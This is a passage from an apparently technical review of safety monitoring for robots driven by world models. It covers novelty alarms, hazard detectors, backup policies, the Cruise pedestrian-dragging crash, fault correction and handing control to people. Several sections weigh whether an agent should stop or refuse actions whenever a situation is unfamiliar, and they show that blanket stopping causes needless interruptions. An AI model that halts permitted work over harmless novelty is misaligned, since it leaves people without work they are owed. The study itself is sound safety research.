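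Adding labels to the world model's training changed little, and the researchers do not explain why. The labels may have mostly reflected walls, which the encoder could account for from the ball's position and velocity. The designs also differ in more than where the labels enter. The safety encoder is a different type of network, has a latent state of 20 numbers instead of 192, and also learned to predict the braking time. In the runs with the planner, the safety encoder's filter used the classifier trained with that encoder, while the others used a standard one. Given the true state, including the block's position, the same standard classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than it did given the safety encoder's output, so refusals depend on how easily a classifier can use the information as well as on whether it is there.

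Mootz and colleagues point out that all these results come from one environment and one world model. The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the calibration data, not to the actions a planner would choose.

### Reconstruction, labels and unknown hazards

Reconstruction gives some protection against the encoder discarding the vase. *Underwater C3-JEPA* (2026) compares a model trained partly by reconstruction with LeWorldModel on recordings of an underwater robot. The model trained with reconstruction had roughly half the error in recovering joint angles and heading from the latent state. It also represented each object separately, so reconstruction may not explain the whole improvement.

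Reconstruction has weaknesses of its own. Suppose the vase covers 1% of the image and the decoder draws bare table there, with brightness wrong by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average squared error is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so the loss penalises the missing vase no more than making the whole image 0.05 too bright. According to *VJEPA* (2026), reconstruction should favour whatever varies most in the image. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026), a model that predicted its observations did much worse than one that predicted latent states when the observations were noisy and the task took 25 planning steps. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) argues that reconstruction need not do worse, because a modified autoencoder beat a joint-embedding model in its simple linear test. A model that reconstructs can also redraw an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one. The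 colour-only wax model, a Dreamer model, failed too, because reconstructing a colour image cannot recover the temperature.

Safety labels target the problem more directly, and in the maze they worked well with a separate encoder, which also leaves the planner unchanged. Engineers have to know what to label, but they can label outcomes such as collisions and spills without naming every object that might be involved. The encoder still learns only the features that predicted those outcomes in the recordings. If no recording contains glass, the labels won't train it to keep a transparent vase.

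An encoder pretrained on a broad collection of images needs no labels and probably keeps more kinds of detail. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian caution that the training behind such encoders may not preserve safety-relevant information. Engineers could check this by encoding pairs of photographs, one with the vase in the way and one without, and comparing the two latent states, though this, too, works only for hazards they have thought of.

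*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the hazard during use. The user supplies a photograph of a situation to avoid, and the filter keeps the robot's latent state from becoming too similar to the photograph's. The researchers trained the filter by treating any image from the recordings as a possible hazard. A real robot arm could then avoid sweeping objects into one area of a table, and avoid a different area when given a new photograph. A person still has to recognize the hazard and have a picture of it. The filter also makes its comparison in a space derived from the world model's latent state, so if the encoder has discarded a vase, photographs of it broken and intact could have nearly the same latent state.

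## Harmless novelty and hazardous novelty

Even when the encoder keeps everything that matters, a signal of unfamiliarity is useful for safety only if unfamiliar situations tend to be dangerous. The second premise of the argument for caution is that they do. For example, a robot that delivers medicine along hospital corridors might meet four situations.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | An empty corridor it uses every day | A staircase it passes every day |
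| New | The same corridor with new wallpaper | A glass door that workers have just installed |

The wallpaper is harmless novelty because the robot can carry on safely, whereas the door is hazardous novelty because carrying on would cause a collision. An unfamiliarity score is low for the corridor and the staircase and high for the wallpaper and the door, so a threshold on it separates familiar situations from unfamiliar ones (the rows of the table) but not safe ones from dangerous ones (the columns). If all four situations were equally common, the alarm would go off in half of the dangerous ones and half of the safe ones, which is no better than chance. It might also miss the door, since an image taken through clean glass shows mostly the familiar corridor.

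Ward and colleagues also tested their small world model on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. They trained the model on 1,028 normal runs, then changed the block's colour to orange or green, or halved or removed its friction. The model's uncertainty was generally higher than normal after all four changes. Ward and colleagues count all four as failures, and the new colours may well have confused a policy that works from images. But the uncertainty score alone doesn't show whether the block's colour or its friction has changed.

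People's labels for the four cases differ from labels based on an unfamiliarity score. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) define a hazard as a source of potential physical harm under normal interaction, and an anomaly as something unexpected in a place, which need not be dangerous. They labelled 610 generated images as safe (213), only anomalous (113), only hazardous (111) or both (173), then asked several vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to assign the same labels.

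The models often mistook unusual scenes for dangerous ones. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, it found 97% of the hazardous images, but only 71% of the images it flagged were hazardous. The test used equal numbers of all four kinds of image, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 40% of the images without a hazard. Showing it four labelled examples reduced this to about 22%, but it then found only 90% of the hazards. Newer models may do better, and real scenes may be harder than generated ones.

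### Changes of appearance and changes of meaning

Researchers usually divide distribution shifts into changes of appearance, such as lighting, colour or texture, and changes of meaning, such as a new kind of object or a familiar object in a strange place. They often call the first covariate shift and the second semantic shift. Ignoring covariate shift and reacting only to semantic shift may be a mistake.

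Some changes of appearance are harmless by design. The benchmark in *MANIGUARD* (2026) recolours the object a robot must handle, or moves the whole tabletop arrangement into another room, while keeping the goal and the safety rules fixed. But a wet hospital floor looks only slightly shinier than a dry one, and it could make a robot slide into a patient. An inflatable flamingo in the corridor is a large change of meaning, but the robot can drive around it.

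| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance changes | New wallpaper | A wet floor |
| Meaning changes | An inflatable flamingo beside the wall | A patient lying on the floor |

The size of a change doesn't show whether it is hazardous either. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes tests for driving models in which small edits to a scene preserve the general context but change what is safe, so that the car should brake, yield or steer away.

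Danger also depends on what the agent does. New wallpaper is harmless by itself, but a robot whose policy has learned to steer by the old pattern might drive into a wall. A monitor that evaluates only the scene would miss this risk.

### Combining novelty with an estimate of failure

One way to add the missing information is to require a second warning sign. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combined the novelty of what a robot observes with the uncertainty of its next actions. Their method, FIPER, is for policies that generate actions by refining random noise, and it works in four steps:

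1. Take a network with fixed random weights, and train a second network to copy its outputs on observations from successful runs. The copy is poor on unfamiliar observations, so the gap between the two outputs measures novelty.
2. Sample a batch of possible action sequences from the policy and measure their entropy. If the samples fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, entropy stays low. It is high when they are scattered.
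3. Add up each score over a short window of recent steps, and set a threshold for each from successful runs.
4. Raise an alarm only if both scores are above their thresholds.

The tests covered three simulated and two real tasks. To cause failures, they changed block sizes, target positions and how a rope bends. The table compares alarms that need both scores with alarms that need either one, for two kinds of threshold.

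| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Varies over the run | 91% | 65% |
| Either score high | Varies over the run | 100% | 5% |
| Both scores high | Constant | 59% | 87% |
| Either score high | Constant | 93% | 43% |

Requiring both scores to be high before raising an alarm removes many false alarms, because a policy often acts confidently in new scenes that it can handle. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 78%, against 69% for logpZO, which uses only the observations. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type using results from these same tasks, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

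The rule also raises no alarm if the robot approaches the familiar staircase with scattered action samples, because the novelty score stays low. Raising an alarm when either score is high would catch this case but would flag 95% of successful runs with the varying threshold and 57% with the constant one. Römer and colleagues also measure whether the robot completes its task, not whether it causes harm. ThriftyDAgger, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help, tests for novelty and risk separately.

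A detector trained on labelled hazards can estimate risk directly. *WAtcher* (2026) describes one that takes the current camera views, the robot's state and about a second of planned movement, and predicts whether the movement would cause a hazardous event. On 300 questions about new scenes, its balanced accuracy averaged 94.2%, compared with 73.0% for the best of ten general-purpose multimodal models without special training. In questions about a knife near a hand, the general-purpose models reacted to the knife but not to the hand's position. The trained detector learns from the planned movement and many labelled examples, so it can also catch familiar dangers, which a novelty score misses.

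Such a detector may still react to harmless changes. *CheckVLA* (2026) describes a risk detector that uses a world model to monitor a mobile robot with an arm. The researchers trained one version with examples of harmless changes labelled as harmless and one without, then tested both on kinds of harmless change that were absent from training. Needless interventions fell from 14.8% to 6.5% with the extra examples, while the share of real problems caught in time fell by only 1.1 percentage points, from 79.0%. The detector had apparently learned to ignore some harmless changes beyond the kinds it was trained on.

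### Measuring novelty only where it matters

Designers can restrict the first score to features that matter instead of adding a second one. FIPER does this to some extent by measuring novelty in the policy's internal features rather than in the raw image, so anything the policy's encoder ignores cannot raise the score.

*RC-NF* (2026) describes a monitor that uses only the robot's state and the paths of the objects involved in the task. It estimates how probable these are together in normal runs and raises an alarm when the probability is low. New wallpaper should have little effect, while a block sliding out of the gripper should lower the probability. However, someone has to decide which objects are relevant. For the delivery robot, these would include the medicine box but probably not the glass door.

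The detector in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses a feature inside the policy that tracks progress on the task. Progress should stall if the robot gets into a state it can't handle. The researchers created such states by adding noise to runs of six tasks. When they scored each decision separately, the detector's AUROC was 0.80 on the tasks whose failures the rival detectors had trained on, and 0.83 on the others. It trained only on normal runs, with no examples of failure. But it would miss harm that happens while the task is going well, such as an arm knocking over a vase on the most direct route to its goal.

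The most direct way to detect only the novelty that matters is to wait for performance to drop. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) starts with a policy that has a guaranteed level of performance in its training environments. If the policy does worse than the guarantee allows, the environment has probably changed in a way that matters.

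Suppose the guarantee is that at most 10% of attempts fail, and 3 of the first 5 attempts in a new building fail. If the building were like the training environments, the chance of at least 3 failures would be

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or less than 1%. New wallpaper that doesn't affect the robot causes no extra failures, so it raises no alarm. The approach needed only a handful of trials in tests with a grasping robot and a drone. But it counts failures that have already happened, which is acceptable for a dropped block and unacceptable for a collision with a patient.

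### Dangers that people point out

People can teach a robot what counts as dangerous by stopping it. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues do this in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The robot then compares its current state x with the states where the person stopped a run and with states from safe runs:

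score = (distance to nearest unsafe state)² − (distance to nearest safe state)²

A low score means that x is closer to a known dangerous case than to a known safe one, and conformal calibration sets the threshold below which the alarm goes off.

This formula can cancel out harmless novelty. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, the robot's position in metres and a wallpaper feature that was 0 in every recording. The robot is now at position 3. The nearest safe state in the recordings was at position 2, and the nearest unsafe one, beside the stairs, was at position 10.

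| | Old wallpaper (0) | New wallpaper (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to nearest unsafe state | 7² = 49 | 7² + 20² = 449 |
| Squared distance to nearest safe state | 1² = 1 | 1² + 20² = 401 |
| Score | 48 | 48 |

A novelty score based only on the distance to safe states would jump from 1 to 401. The combined score stays at 48 because the new wallpaper is equally far from the safe and the unsafe recordings, so its effect cancels out. For the same reason, the combined score would fail to detect the glass door if no recording of either kind contained one.

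The experiments support both halves of this. Feldman and colleagues tested the system on their simulated quadcopter, whose planner didn't know about the obstacles in a room. Without warnings, the quadcopter crashed in 52% of runs. A score that used only the distance to safe states raised many false alarms whenever a flight began far from the recorded ones. The combined score did best at every miss rate they tried.

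In another test, the system was built only from flights that began on one side of the room, so no unsafe recording included a collision with the pillars on the other side. The miss rate rose as more flights began on the other side. When a quarter of the recorded crashes came from that side, the miss rate stayed close to the 5% target, so a few examples of a danger were enough, though the system could not infer a danger that was absent from its recordings.

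The labels also depend on who gives them. For flights with a real quadcopter, one of the researchers reviewed 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, some because the aircraft passed too close above a table, which another reviewer might have allowed.

The AnySafe filter lets the user choose the danger at the time of use by supplying a photograph of a situation to avoid. Agrawal and colleagues found that the world model's latent states were a poor basis for judging how similar two situations are. In a simulated driving task, a filter that compared these states directly classified safe and unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 76%. Balanced accuracy rose to 94% after they trained a small extra network to make similarity match the car's real distance from the place in the photograph.

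The user can also choose how much distance to keep. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the same filter with examples that counted positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres of the photographed place as too close. The car's nearest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively. On the real robot arm, one photograph showed objects between two regions on which the researchers had trained separate fixed filters. AnySafe recognized the new place as unsafe, but none of the fixed filters did.

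This solves part of the problem with human labels, because the user can add a danger without retraining the filter. However, it has been shown to work only for photographs similar to the world model's training images, and the extra network needed many labels of object positions.

### Asking a larger model whether an anomaly matters

The text used to train large language models describes far more dangers than any robot has encountered. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, used such a model as a second check on a novelty alarm. Their fast detector converts a text description of the scene into a vector and compares it with vectors from the robot's past experience. If it finds no close match, a larger model determines whether the anomaly requires a fallback, such as landing elsewhere.

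Language models were tested on written scenarios for an air taxi, in which they had to decide whether something unusual called for a fallback. A nearby fighter jet did, while an unusual plane on a known flight path did not. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. The much smaller Llama 2 model did so in 52% and 46%, which is barely better than guessing. In a test with a real drone, a fast detector flagged an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, and a larger model correctly let the landing continue.

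The fast detector took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's computer, but GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to answer, so the planner has to keep its fallback options open while it waits. The system queries GPT-4 only when the fast detector goes off. This reduces false alarms, but it doesn't help with familiar dangers or a glass door that the detector misses.

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) have a large model do the slow reasoning before an emergency, by listing the kinds of failure that might occur in the environment, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". While the robot operates, a smaller model turns the list and descriptions of nearby objects into vectors. The system treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer to one of the listed failures than the robot's safe experiences usually are. A person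 and a ladder were each safe in the robot's records, but the system identified a person on a ladder as a danger.

With ten listed failures and the best of three embedding models for each setting, balanced accuracy was 97% for a boat, 90% for a road vehicle and 90% for a real four-legged robot. With one embedding model used throughout, it was 97%, 89% and 73%. Asking the reasoning model o3-mini directly gave 83%, 83% and 87%, which was more accurate on the robot than using the list with the single embedding model. Using the list is much faster when danger arises.

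These methods work only when a failure can be explained in words. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a language model's judgements matched human intuition about strange scenes, but that policies trained end to end, directly from images to actions, sometimes failed in ways that a description of the scene could not explain. For example, a language model can recognize that a fire is dangerous, but it cannot predict that new wallpaper will make a robot turn the wrong way.

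### Should an agent treat everything new as dangerous?

UNISafe takes the simplest approach by treating any transition its model can't predict as a failure. The case for this is stronger than the wallpaper example suggests. Nobody can list every hazard in advance, and the methods above miss dangers that resemble nothing in their labels, photographs or lists. An agent's estimate of risk is also least reliable in unfamiliar situations, because it comes from the same kind of training data. And a collision can injure someone for life, which is far worse than losing a minute to a needless stop.

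The cost argument can be made exact. If p is the probability that carrying on leads to harm, H the cost of that harm and C the cost of stopping, then stopping is worthwhile when

p × H > C

Suppose that out of 1,000 situations, 80 are new and 4 of those are dangerous, while 920 are familiar and 20 of those are dangerous. An agent that knows only whether a situation is new should put the probability of danger at 5% if it is new and about 2.2% if it is familiar.

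| Cost of harm compared with a stop | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 20 times | Never stop |
| 20 to 46 times | Stop only in new situations |
| More than 46 times | Always stop |

So the fact that harm is worse than a stop doesn't by itself justify stopping for novelty. If harm is 500 times as bad as a stop, the same reasoning implies that the robot should never leave its charging station. The rule "stop when it's new" is best only within a range of such ratios, and that range depends on how much more dangerous new situations are than familiar ones. If just 1 of the 920 familiar situations were dangerous, the rule would be best when harm is between 20 and 920 times as bad as a stop. The defence is therefore most convincing for an agent whose familiar surroundings are already very safe, such as a robot in a well-designed factory cell.

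The main objection is that most new things are harmless. In this example, 76 of the 80 alarms would be false, and the alarm would still miss 20 of the 24 dangers because they were familiar. A home or hospital changes constantly, so a robot relying on this alarm would often be interrupted. Jing and Boularias acknowledge a related weakness in their novelty penalty for planners, which favours reliability by biasing the planner against unseen states.

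Both sides agree that p is higher for some new situations than for others, and they disagree mostly about whether an agent can tell which ones. A second signal that even roughly separated the 4 dangerous new situations from the 76 harmless ones would improve on both rules. The results from *CheckVLA* and FIPER suggest that rough separation is possible, at least for task failures and for changes similar to those the researchers tested.

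### Learning about dangers before meeting them

An agent that hasn't touched a particular glass door can learn that it is dangerous only from other evidence, and only if the new danger has something in common with what that evidence covers.

Simulated or staged accidents can teach a detector how harm happens. A detector that has learned that a fast-moving arm hurts a hand might recognize the danger with an unfamiliar tool, because force and distance matter more than the tool's appearance, but only if its inputs include force or distance. Engineers can test this by leaving one kind of accident out of the training data and checking whether the detector catches it. Feldman and colleagues' test with the missing pillars shows how badly a detector can do on unfamiliar accidents when it relies on closeness to recorded ones.

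Training on scenes that vary in harmless ways teaches a detector which differences to ignore. Wallpaper, lighting and object colours are easy to vary, and *CheckVLA*'s results suggest that the benefit extends to variations that weren't in the training data. However, the detector may also learn to ignore a feature that matters elsewhere. If every shiny floor in the training data was dry, for example, it could learn that shine is harmless.

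Written knowledge covers the widest range of dangers, because people have described accidents that no robot has recorded. A language model can learn from text that glass doors are hard to see and that people walk into them. To apply this knowledge, the robot still has to detect the door's handle or frame in the image and predict how its own policy will react. A person's warnings and photographs provide similar knowledge about one place.

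If a new danger has nothing in common with this evidence, its unfamiliarity is the only warning. The agent then has to rely on how dangerous unfamiliar situations are on average, and whether it should stop depends on how much would be lost by stopping and whether stopping is itself safe.

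## Stopping, retreating or correcting the model after an alarm

The fourth premise of the argument for caution is that some available response is safer than carrying on. That response is often to stop, which is safe for some agents and dangerous for others.

### Recoverable states

A state is recoverable if the backup policy can bring the agent from there to a resting condition without causing harm on the way. Mootz and colleagues write the set of recoverable states as

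C = { x : x₀, …, x_H ∉ F and x_H ∈ T }

Here x₀ is the current state x, and each later state results from one more step of the backup policy. F is the set of failures, T is the set of resting conditions, and H is the number of steps allowed. A resting condition must be harmless, and the backup policy must be able to keep the agent in it.

Braking brings a slow wheeled robot to a state it can remain in. At 0.5 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it stops within 13 centimetres and can then stand in the corridor for hours. For some other agents, stopping does not lead to a state they can remain in.

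| Agent | What happens after it stops | A better backup |
|---|---|---|
| Slow wheeled robot | Nothing gets worse | None needed |
| Drone | It falls if the motors stop, and can hover only until the battery runs out | Land on clear ground |
| Car in a motorway lane | Traffic behind may hit it | Move to the hard shoulder |
| Arm holding a pan of oil over a lit burner | The oil keeps heating | Move the pan off the burner |

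If the agent starts in a recoverable state, the backup policy always keeps it in one:

1. From a recoverable state, the backup passes only through harmless states and ends at rest.
2. After one backup step, the rest of that path is still harmless and still ends at rest.
3. The backup keeps a resting agent at rest, so the path can continue for as many steps as before. The new state is therefore recoverable too.

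The agent can then refuse any number of actions in a row. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and it doesn't cover an agent that can no longer recover when the alarm goes off.

### How fast the alarm has to be

Suppose a hazard arises at time 0. The alarm goes off after a detection delay d, and the backup starts after a further reaction time r. Until then the original policy stays in control. If τ is the last moment at which the agent is still recoverable, the backup works only if

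d + r < τ

For a robot driving at speed v towards a glass door at distance D, with deceleration b, τ is easy to calculate. The robot covers v(d + r) before it brakes and v²/2b while braking, and the total must be less than D. Dividing by v gives

d + r < D/v − v/2b

With the door 2 metres away and b = 1, the robot has 1.5 seconds before it must start braking at a speed of 1 metre per second, 0.58 seconds at 1.5 metres per second, and none at 2. The detector for surgical robots described earlier, with an average delay of 0.98 seconds, could be fast enough at the lowest speed but not at the other two. The delay d can be close to zero for ensemble disagreement, but it is at least one step for prediction error. Driving more slowly, even before anything has gone wrong, leaves more time for a slow alarm.

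### Learned and hand-written backups

The proof about recoverable states uses the real dynamics. A backup policy learned on world-model rollouts stops the agent in the model, and it stops the real agent only if the model is right. But an alarm for unfamiliar situations goes off mostly where the model may be wrong.

Suppose a cleaner has waxed the floor, which halves the robot's braking to 0.5 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, the model predicts a stop within 0.5 metres, but the robot needs 1 metre. If the door is 0.6 metres away, the model classifies the state as recoverable, but the robot hits the door at 0.63 metres per second.

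A hand-written rule to brake fully would also act too late here, but braking would still be the right action. A learned backup can choose the wrong action, such as steering towards a gap that exists only in the model. UNISafe partly addresses this by stopping the robot when even the learned backup is too uncertain. Mootz and colleagues used braking as the backup in their maze and labelled its results in the simulator, so their filter learned where braking works from the simulator's physics, not from the world model's predictions. Collecting such labels on a real robot would require testing the backup in many states, including some where it fails.

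Hand-written backups depend on the designers' assumptions about each situation, and on the agent recognizing which situation it is in.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

Cruise operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software would often make a car pull over out of traffic after a collision and at other times keep it still, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

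On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which suspended Cruise's permit, says that this manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, gives the same account in its *Consent Order*, which set a $1.5 million penalty after Cruise's first two crash reports left out the dragging. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

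Pulling over was meant to be the cautious choice. Cruise reported that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore made the car pull over when it should have stayed still. The timings below come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which reconstructs them from the partly redacted investigation that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
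| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.41 | The software predicts a collision |
| −0.25 | It sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | The software detects the wheel slip and starts to slow the car |
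| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The initial impact illustrates the timing condition. Koopman reports that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have avoided contact. The car was moving at 8.2 metres per second. At an assumed hard-braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, it needed 4.2 metres to stop and had to start braking within about 0.28 seconds. It took longer than that, with a detection delay of 0.37 seconds and a reaction time of 0.16 seconds, 0.53 in total. An alarm triggered by the collision in the next lane would have given the car more than two extra seconds.

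The car could have stayed still after its first stop, but it moved again 0.05 seconds later. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact. By then the car "was already pulling over to the side", according to one of them in the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with another California regulator. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for the remote staff's confirmation could have avoided the dragging.

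The car stopped dragging the woman because of a mismatch between its expected and actual motion. The software never recognized that a person was trapped, but without its response to wheel slip, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). An alarm similar to prediction error therefore limited the harm, although the car took 5 seconds to stop after the wheel began to spin.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. It said the updated software would have kept the car still. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

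The case shows that a backup action can be harmful when the agent has misjudged its situation. It doesn't show that staying still is always better, since pulling over might be right on a motorway. Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until its software has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone under the vehicle.

### Correcting a fault without retraining

An agent that stops has to be restarted, so researchers have also looked for responses that let it keep working. In *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) correct faults that change every command before it reaches the motors, such as a slipped joint that rotates each movement by 10 degrees or a weak motor that halves it. They do this without changing the world model's weights.

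The method asks which fault would best explain the latest observation. For each kind of fault, the world model calculates how a small amount of it would move the predicted latent state, and the method checks how far the observed state moved in that direction. With a single kind of fault and a single latent number, the estimate is

δ̂ = Σ J r/σ² ÷ Σ J²/σ²

where r is the prediction error, J is how far one degree of rotation moves the prediction, σ is the model's normal error, and the sums run over the recorded steps.

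Suppose a latent state has 100 numbers, each with a normal error of 0.1, and a 10-degree rotation shifts just one of them by 0.2. The rotation raises the expected total squared error from 1.00 to 1.04, but the total normally varies by about 0.14, so an alarm on the total would miss the fault. In the number that shifted, the change is twice the normal error. With J = 0.02 per degree, an observed error of 0.2 in that number gives an estimated rotation of 10 degrees with a standard error of 5 degrees, and 25 such steps would reduce the standard error to 1 degree.

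Total error can even fall when something breaks. A weak motor moves the arm less, and small movements are easier to predict.

The alarm goes off when the estimate is larger than normal fluctuations would usually produce, with a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. In the example, the test value is (10/5)² = 4, just above the threshold of 3.84 for a single kind of fault. The 5% rate is approximate and assumes that the model's errors on later normal runs resemble those used for calibration. After an alarm, the planner applies the opposite change to its commands, such as rotating them by −10 degrees, and immediately replans.

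The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks, with random faults that combined rotations of up to 45 degrees with stronger or weaker movements.

| Condition | Pushing a T-shaped block | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 87.3% | 52.0% |
| Fault, no correction | 65.0% | 37.8% |
| Fault, corrected by the method | 86.2% | 43.2% |
| Fault, planner told the true fault after its first movement | 86.4% | 44.0% |
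| Fault, five methods that retrain part of the model | 60.0–67.3% | 33.8–39.1% |

The correction did almost as well as knowing the fault. It recovered less on the cube task, partly because some corrected commands were stronger than the arm accepts. Without the alarm, the method corrected for faults that didn't exist, which lowered success on the normal cube task by 7.5 percentage points.

On the real arm with the rotated joint, the correction reduced the typical miss from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5 millimetres, about the size of the arm's ordinary variation. In a second test, the researchers drew three faults at random and kept them sealed until the session. The method achieved 92–94% of the improvement possible with the true values.

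These results depend on two conditions that a single robot may not meet. In the simulations, the method pooled data from 50 runs with the same fault, as if a whole fleet had it. One robot alone got 86% of the possible gain, but needed up to 16 episodes. On the real arm, the model's own bias varied between sessions, so Li and colleagues compared each estimate with normal movements from the same session. A fault already present at startup would leave no normal movements to compare against.

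### Retraining after a rise in prediction error

Li and colleagues' method can correct only faults that it can describe as changes to commands. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) instead lets the agent retrain itself after any change. Its DreamerV3 agent predicts its observations and rewards 15 steps ahead. If the average error of either prediction is more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the agent starts retraining its world model and policy while it continues to operate. It retrains only on data from after the change, and stops retraining when its errors and training losses settle.

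They tested this in three settings:

- **Simulated two-legged walker.** They halved the gear ratio of a random joint, and the walker lost its balance. In under 10,000 steps, or 2 minutes of simulated time, it was walking again and earning slightly less reward than before.
- **Simulated four-legged robot.** They cut the speed of one hind leg's motors to a third. Walking became stable after about 5,000 steps on average, or 4 minutes. In one run the training never settled, and the attempt ended in failure.
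- **Real model car.** They moved an agent trained in simulation to a car at one-tenth scale. It drove jerkily and crashed, then became stable after about 8 minutes. Its reward took about 40,000 steps to return to the simulated level.

They then put socks on the car's rear wheels to make them slippery. The car sometimes spun out in bends and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average error in its predicted observations barely changed. The error in turning speed rose sharply, but averaging it with the errors in the other measurements hid the rise. The agent eventually learned to drive a little more slowly. The drop in reward was a clearer sign of the problem than the average error, but many robots have no reliable measure of reward outside training.

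### Learning the wrong lesson

An agent that adapts to an unfamiliar world without supervision can learn something false or harmful. In Li and colleagues' comparison, four of the five methods that retrain part of the model did worse on both tasks than the uncorrected model. The researchers suggest these methods adjusted too many parameters on too little data, so the fault distorted the model's picture of the world. Domberg and Schildbach's agent collected thousands of steps before it settled, which probably helps explain why it usually recovered.

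Retraining can also stop the alarm while the danger remains. Once the model predicts a damaged leg's movement accurately, the prediction error returns to normal, even if the joint is about to break. The agent also learns only what its reward covers. The model car was rewarded for speed and penalized for hitting the track boundary, so retraining would not teach it to avoid a person who stepped onto the track. Domberg and Schildbach also discard all data from before a change, which keeps outdated experience from slowing the adaptation, but the agent may lose skills that it needs again later.

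Li and colleagues' method is less exposed to this because it estimates only four or six numbers, but it can still be wrong about the cause. If the arm moves half as far as commanded because it is pressing against the vase, the method might attribute the error to a weak motor and correct it by pushing twice as hard. Its check for errors that no change to the commands can explain might catch this, but the faults it corrected in the experiments really were changes to the commands.

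Adapting also takes time, and the agent keeps acting meanwhile, so it is reasonable only where the agent's mistakes do little harm. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that their agent has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. They suggest that a factory inspection robot with a damaged joint should adapt just enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, while a rover stuck on another planet with nobody to help should keep trying, even at the risk of further damage.

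## Asking a person for help

Unlike a rover on another planet, most robots can reach someone who can decide for them. A person may recognize a hazard missing from the robot's recordings, such as the glass door in the hospital corridor, and may also know what the robot was supposed to do. To get this help, the agent needs a trigger that goes off early enough, a safe way to wait, something to show the person, and an answer before it has to act.

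### Waiting for an answer

The delivery robot has about a second before it must brake for the glass door, and a person usually needs longer than that to look up, understand a picture and decide. So the robot should brake first and ask afterwards. The Cruise car didn't wait for its remote staff, who connected too late to keep it still.

A robot that uses no language can ask for help by showing pictures. It can put the latest camera image beside the image its world model predicted for that moment, so the person can see where they differ. Before moving, it can play the predicted result of its proposed movement. Some of the detectors described earlier can also mark the part of the image where the prediction looks unreliable. V-JEPA 2 has no decoder to turn its predictions into images, but a robot using it could show the recorded frames whose latent states are closest to the prediction. The person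 can also answer without words by taking the controls, choosing one of several predicted results, or letting the robot carry on.

However, a forecast can look convincing and still be wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that the gripper will pass through the middle of the table while the vase stays standing, the person sees a video of a successful movement. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a person may also fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one they would never take themselves. This is a reason to ask the person to do the difficult part rather than approve the robot's plan.

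### Robots that hand over control

The earliest of these robot methods comes from imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy an expert's actions. In a procedure called DAgger, the robot acts part of the time, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the robot reaches, and the robot retrains on the larger set of examples. This takes the robot into situations the expert would not have visited, some of which may be dangerous.

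Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, trained ten policies on the same examples and let the robot act only when

‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

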